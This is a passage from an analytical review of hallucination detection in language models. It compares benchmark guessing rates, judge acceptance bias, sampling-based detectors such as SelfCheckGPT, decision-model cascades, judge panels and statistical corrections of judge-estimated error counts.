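The most recent figures on overconfidence come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but they measure something other than detection. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions with open answers. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is easier to understand as a guessing rate:

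guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and declined to answer the rest of the time. The rate of wrong answers for GPT-6.2 Sol, measured the same way, was 55%.

Rates for other developers' models differ a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

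The guessing rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it doesn't show what share of the model's answers are wrong. The table below gives estimates of that share, based on the October figures. The estimate for Claude also uses the firm's overall score, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were wrong |
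|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude gave the most right answers and the most wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Choosing a detector's threshold involves a similar tradeoff.

Abstention, or declining to answer, happens while the model is answering, before there is any finished text for a detector to check. A model might abstain readily and still accept every false statement it is shown, or guess freely and then catch many of its guesses when asked to check them.

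The two abilities do affect each other's scores. Suppose Claude and Carbon each checked their own answers, and Claude caught half of its 17 errors while Carbon caught none of its five. Claude would have the better detection rate but would still pass eight or nine wrong answers, compared with Carbon's five. Comparisons of detection rates on models' own text should therefore also report how many errors each model made.

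Guessing rates can change quickly from one of a company's models to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis found that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, cut this to 51% in September while gaining four points in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's accuracy as 63%, so wrong answers fell from about 38 to about 19 per 100 questions. Guessing less would by itself have lowered accuracy, since some of the abandoned guesses would have been right. GPT-6 Astra must therefore also have gained knowledge or become better at identifying which of its answers were correct.

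The rate then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the updated version of the test. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changes this large between closely related models suggest that guessing depends heavily on choices made for each release, such as whether training rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know.

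A model's measured hallucination rate also depends on the test. Argon's rate fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, after Artificial Analysis updated the questions, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved. Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% and changed the figure to 2% within hours. Even as a share of all questions, the model's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience came to about 19%, so OpenAI must have used much easier questions or a different definition of an error.

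### Thresholds depend more on the task than on the generation

Two older tests used both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which allows a direct check of whether acceptance bias has changed between generations. The table compares their results. The models judged the sentences by Kadotani and colleagues without a reference, but they had the right answer when judging EMBER's plainly worded answers. The EMBER values are calculated from the published acceptance rates for GPT-4's answers.

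| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences, no reference | d' = 1.0, c = +1.27 | d' = 1.1, c = +1.27 |
| EMBER, right answer supplied | d' = 2.0, c = −0.1 | d' = 2.5, c = −0.1 |

Within each test, the criterion was almost the same for both models, but it differed by more than 1.3 between the tests. Both models leaned strongly towards acceptance in one test and slightly towards flagging in the other. The tests differ in their prompts as well as in whether the model had the right answer, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Discrimination improved with the newer model, but mainly when it had the right answer to compare with.

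Later models don't follow a simple trend either. GPT-4o came after GPT-4 Turbo, yet on EMBER it leaned more towards acceptance, with a c of about +0.3. By 2026, gpt-6-sol leaned towards flagging when it compared texts with their sources. In OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 was close to neutral, with a c of about +0.1 on reports by AI agents. Current models don't necessarily accept nearly everything the way GPT-4 Turbo did on one test, but Claude's balanced result on another doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

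Prompts still have a large effect on recent models. In the labelling study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4's c rose from about −1.5 to about −0.1 when the prompt asked for factual errors instead of claims that the reference didn't support. Much of that shift comes from applying a different rule, but a user who sees only the flags could easily mistake it for a change in the model.

The clearest difference between generations is that newer models are more accurate, which explains much of the fall in overconfidence from GPT-3.5 to o1. Self-preference and guessing vary so much among models released around the same time that the developer's training choices probably matter more than the release date. The evidence suggests that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5 at detecting hallucinations in claims that a model can work out or compare with a reference, but little or no better when it has to recall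 the facts.

That last result most needs an update. Researchers could give GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the factual sentences Kadotani and colleagues used, along with false statements that each model had written unprompted. The shared sentences would show whether newer models detect hallucinations better, and each model's own false statements would show whether any improvement extends to checking their own text.

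## Trials of ways to reduce missed hallucinations

Developers can miss fewer hallucinations by switching to a newer model, or by keeping the model and changing the check. Earlier sections covered having the detector reason before its verdict, giving it relevant facts, and presenting its answer as the user's. The remedies below involve no longer asking the model whether its text is true, putting that question to a different kind of model or to a panel, or correcting a lenient judge's totals afterwards.

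### Asking the original question again

A model that calls its own answer correct may still give a different answer when it gets the original question again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector on this idea. Its most accurate version works as follows:

1. Split the model's response into sentences.
2. Give the model the same request several more times, with some randomness in its output.
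3. For each sentence and each new sample, ask a model whether the sample supports the sentence.
4. Count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average over the samples.
5. Flag sentences whose average is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a model writes that the musician Paul Mounsey is from Ireland. Of three new samples, two give Scotland and one gives Ireland. The sentence scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. If all three samples name Ireland, the sentence scores 0, the same as a true sentence that the model repeats every time.

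Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem of errors that the model repeats consistently. If the model gives the wrong country 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that three samples will all repeat it. Twenty samples will probably include one or two that say "Scotland" instead, but the expected inconsistency score is only 0.1, and a threshold low enough to flag that would also flag every true statement the model makes with 90% consistency.

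Sampling addresses acceptance bias and ownership bias because the model never has to judge whether its own text is correct. It does not help with false claims that the model repeats consistently across samples.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in about 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain an error, averaged over all thresholds. Random flagging would score 73%. Sampling scored 93.4%, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities, which needs no extra samples, scored 87.5%.

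The paper doesn't give a false alarm rate, but it does report scores for the reverse task, picking out the accurate sentences. Sampling scored 67.1%, compared with 27.0% for random choice. So, averaged over thresholds, about a third of the sentences that the method would pass still contained an error. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score to 73.1%.

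The method also takes a lot of computation. A typical passage had eight sentences, so using 20 samples meant generating 20 extra passages and asking 160 yes-or-no questions. Four samples worked nearly as well. The method's scores for whole passages then had a correlation of 0.76 with human scores, compared with 0.78 for 20 samples.

### Combining several signals

Repeated errors are common in newer models too. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave seven sets of questions and other tasks to models including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They usually drew ten answers to each item and grouped those with similar meanings. In 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the test, all the answers fell into a single group, which makes semantic entropy zero.

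The model did not repeat every one of these errors exactly. Answers are grouped by a numerical measure of how similar they are as a whole, and a long financial summary with one wrong figure is very similar to the same summary with the right one. The 99% comes from a test of such summaries, so comparing them sentence by sentence might have found disagreements that this method missed.

Pawar and colleagues added a second signal, the probabilities of the individual tokens. When all the answers formed one group, hallucinated cases typically had more token uncertainty than non-hallucinated ones on six of the seven tests. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated cases had less token uncertainty than the median non-hallucinated case, so neither signal would detect them.

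Small classifiers that learned from labelled examples how to weight the two signals were the most dependable of the 13 methods tested. They had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and test, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20.

For GPT-5.4, the best method on each test still had a modest AUROC, between 0.67 and 0.81. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a threshold that allows 5% false alarms would catch only about 15% to 35% of hallucinations. A threshold that makes the rates of misses and false alarms equal would catch 62% to 73%, but would also flag 27% to 38% of the sound answers. These figures are optimistic, because nobody would know in advance which of the 13 methods would do best.

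The appendix includes a prompt for a judge that is given no reference answer, but the paper never scores that judge as a detector, so it can't show whether ten samples and a trained classifier work better than one direct question. GPT-4.1 also supplied the labels, so some of the apparent misses and false alarms may be labelling errors.

### Decision models

The main advantage of decision models is their lower cost. They also give a probability with each verdict, so a developer can move the threshold without rewriting the prompt, which helps against acceptance bias. They don't look anything up, so they can't supply missing knowledge.

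Liu and colleagues compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, an ordinary model judge, on five kinds of error. They also tried a cascade, in which the most accurate decision model judges everything and passes its least confident verdicts to the next. They used one part of the data to choose how many verdicts to pass on and the rest to measure the cascade's accuracy. The table gives balanced accuracy.

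| Kind of error | Best single decision model | Cascade | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| Invented or unverifiable claim | 82.7% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| Not supported by the source | 82.7% | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1% | 71.4% | 78.9% |

On the first three kinds, the cascade performed about as well as gpt-6-sol for 1% to 3% of the cost. Its small leads could be due to chance. It didn't help with contradictions inside a text, where even the best model's less confident verdicts were better than the other models'. Simple majority voting among three decision models raised accuracy by about a point on the first two kinds and lowered it on the other three.

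The paper gives only balanced accuracy for the cascades, so their false alarm rates are unknown. It gives both miss and false alarm rates for single judges, and the next table shows these for factual contradictions, which the judges had to find without outside evidence. The natural errors come from ChatGPT and Llama answers that people had annotated, and the planted ones are single errors that GPT-4o inserted.

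| Judge | Natural errors caught | Sound answers flagged | Planted errors caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 72% | 42% | 59% | 6% |
| gpt-6-luna (decision model) | 95% | 63% | 73% | 27% |
| gpt-6-sol | 83% | 48% | 72% | 12% |

On natural errors, gpt-6-sol leaned towards flagging, with a c of about −0.45. Its detection rate was 83%, but it also flagged nearly half of the sound answers, a false alarm rate that few users would accept. GPT-4 Turbo had leaned strongly the other way on planted errors. Different prompts may account for much of the change, since Liu and colleagues told the judges to flag a whole response if even one claim was false.

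Discrimination was also much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. For gpt-6-sol, d' was about 1.0 on natural errors and 1.8 on planted ones, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.89. An AUROC of 0.76 is within the range of the best sampling methods for GPT-5.4. The tests differ too much to rank the methods, but sampling has no obvious advantage here over asking a current model directly.

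On responses that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written from a source document, pplx had a balanced accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing, compared with 80% for gpt-6-sol. The strong overall result for pplx came from text by Llama 2 and Mistral, where it reached 85%. It also caught 96% of the responses with three or more unsupported passages, but only 57% of those with one. A developer whose model makes only rare, subtle errors will probably get results closer to the lower figures.

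### Asking for confidence without an answer

Models are more confident in an answer that is presented as their own. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, avoid this by asking for the model's confidence before it answers. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, they show the model ten questions and ask how many it could answer correctly, then ask for the answers in a separate prompt.

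The fairest comparison is with a prompt that has the model answer the same ten questions and then estimate how many it got right, because only the answering differs. Averaged over nine sets of science questions, leaving out the answers cut the expected calibration error from 17.9 to 13.2 points for GPT-4o, from 24.7 to 14.5 for Llama 3 70B and from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet. (These averages come from the results for each subject. The paper's summary column swaps GPT-4o's and Claude's figures, so the 58.4% reduction from ordinary prompting that it reports for GPT-4o is really Claude's. GPT-4o's was 43%.)

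The gain came from hard questions. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its calibration error rose from 1.4 points with ordinary prompting to 17.1 with the new method, because its confidence was now too low. GPT-4o's confidence was also too low with the new method on 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA. It got 36% right, and its average confidence fell from 78% when it answered first to 25% when it didn't, or from 42 points too high to 11 points too low. The paper gives the calibration error in the second case as 6, which can't be right, since this error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

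This method can't detect individual hallucinations, because an estimate that six out of ten answers are right doesn't identify the four wrong ones. It therefore has no detection rate or false alarm rate. It could help a developer decide which topics to keep away from a model, or which batches of answers to have people check.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can reduce acceptance bias by flagging an item after only a few objections. Jain and colleagues tested this with their 14 judges of programming feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, less than many of the judges caught alone, because many objections were needed to outvote the lenient judges. Flagging an item when at least four judges objected caught 30.9%, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%.

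In the running example of 1,000 answers with 75 errors, the four-objection rule would catch about 23 errors and flag 42 right answers. The single judge caught 19 errors and flagged 37 right answers, so the thirteen extra judges would catch about four more errors.

The panel gains so little because its judges make correlated mistakes. If each of 14 judges independently caught 25% of errors and wrongly flagged 4% of right answers, the four-objection rule would catch about 48% of errors and wrongly flag only 0.2% of right answers. The actual judges tended to miss the same errors and object to the same valid feedback.

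The panel's d' was about 1.2, not much above the 1.07 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% on its own. So most of the difference between the panel and its strictest member again comes from where the threshold is set. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of objections to require, and another task might need a different number.

The four-objection rule did have the practical advantage of being almost unaffected by missing verdicts, because it counts only actual objections. The judges failed to return a usable verdict for 9.7% of the items, often because they misquoted the feedback they were judging. A majority rule that requires eight votes of "valid" treats a missing verdict as an objection. Before the researchers repaired the data, this put the majority rule's estimate of one model's share of valid feedback off by 14.8 percentage points.

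### Correcting the total

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to find each error, only to know how many there are, for example to choose between two models. A judge's leniency then matters less, provided that its size is known. The share of answers that a judge accepts is:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

- θ is the true share of right answers
- q1 is the share of right answers that the judge accepts
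- q0 is the share of wrong answers that it flags, which is its detection rate

Right answers that the judge accepts make up the first part of p, and wrong answers that it misses make up the second. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for θ, a correction that dates from 1978:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The correction works only if q0 + q1 is greater than 1, that is, if the judge does better than chance. In the running example, the judge rejects 25% of wrong answers (q0 = 0.25) and accepts 96% of right ones (q1 = 0.96). It therefore accepts 888 of the 925 right answers and, on average, 56.25 of the 75 wrong ones, so the share it accepts, p, is 0.94425. Taken at face value, that implies about 56 errors. The correction gives 0.19425 / 0.21 = 0.925, the true share of right answers.

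This result depends on knowing q0 and q1 exactly. The table shows what happens if a developer's estimate of either is slightly off.

| q0 used | q1 used | Estimated share right | Estimated errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.925 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.902 | 98 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.939 | 61 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.971 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.883 | 117 |

A five-point error in q0 moves the estimate by about two points, while a one-point error in q1 moves it by more than four because right answers far outnumber wrong ones. Both effects are large because the formula divides by q0 + q1 − 1, which is only 0.21 for this judge. For a judge with q0 = 0.9 and q1 = 0.96, the divisor would be 0.86, and the same errors would change the estimate much less.

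Jain and colleagues solve the same equation for many judges and models at once. Their 14 judges each checked feedback from 14 models, which gives 196 acceptance rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns: the true share of valid feedback for each model, and a q0 and q1 for each judge. Without human labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 percentage points, because a lenient judge checking bad feedback and a fair judge checking good feedback produce similar acceptance rates. Human labels for some of the models help distinguish the two cases. With one labelled set, the regression matched the best voting rule, and with five, the largest error in a model's estimated share fell to 1.2 points.

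That last figure, 1.2 points, is less impressive than it sounds because only six models had human labels. Each test used five of them for calibration and the sixth for testing, and the figure is the average over six such tests.

Neither correction identifies any further errors. In the running example, the judge still flags the same 56 answers, of which 19 are wrong and 37 are right. The correction shows that about 56 more errors remain among the 944 answers the judge accepted, but those answers all have the same verdict, so a person would have to check them all to find the errors. Knowing the number of errors is enough for comparing models, but it doesn't protect a reader who relies on one of the answers.

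Developers could instead use the labels needed for the correction to measure accuracy directly, an alternative that Lee and colleagues address. In the running example, labelling 200 randomly chosen answers gives the share of right ones to within about 4 percentage points. If the developer uses 200 labels to estimate q0 and q1 instead, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 15 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. For a judge with equal q0 and q1, both must be above about 85% before the correction can do better than direct labelling, and at that level it does so only when about half the answers are right.

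On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven recent judges the researchers tried was accurate enough to pass this test, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did pass on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Applying the correction to the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena removed most of the bias, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The correction makes most sense when labels already exist and a developer can reuse them for each new model.

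Reusing labels assumes that q0 and q1 stay the same from one model's text to the next. The correction still works if a new model makes more or fewer errors, but not if its errors are harder for the judge to spot. In the test by Kamoi and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 caught a much smaller share of its own errors than of Llama 2's. Suppose the judge in the running example has a q0 of 0.25 on other models' text but only 0.10 on its own. If it checks 1,000 of its own answers, 75 of them wrong, it will accept about 956. A correction based on 0.25 would then give an estimate of about 21 errors. To avoid this, the developer would need human labels for the judge's own text.
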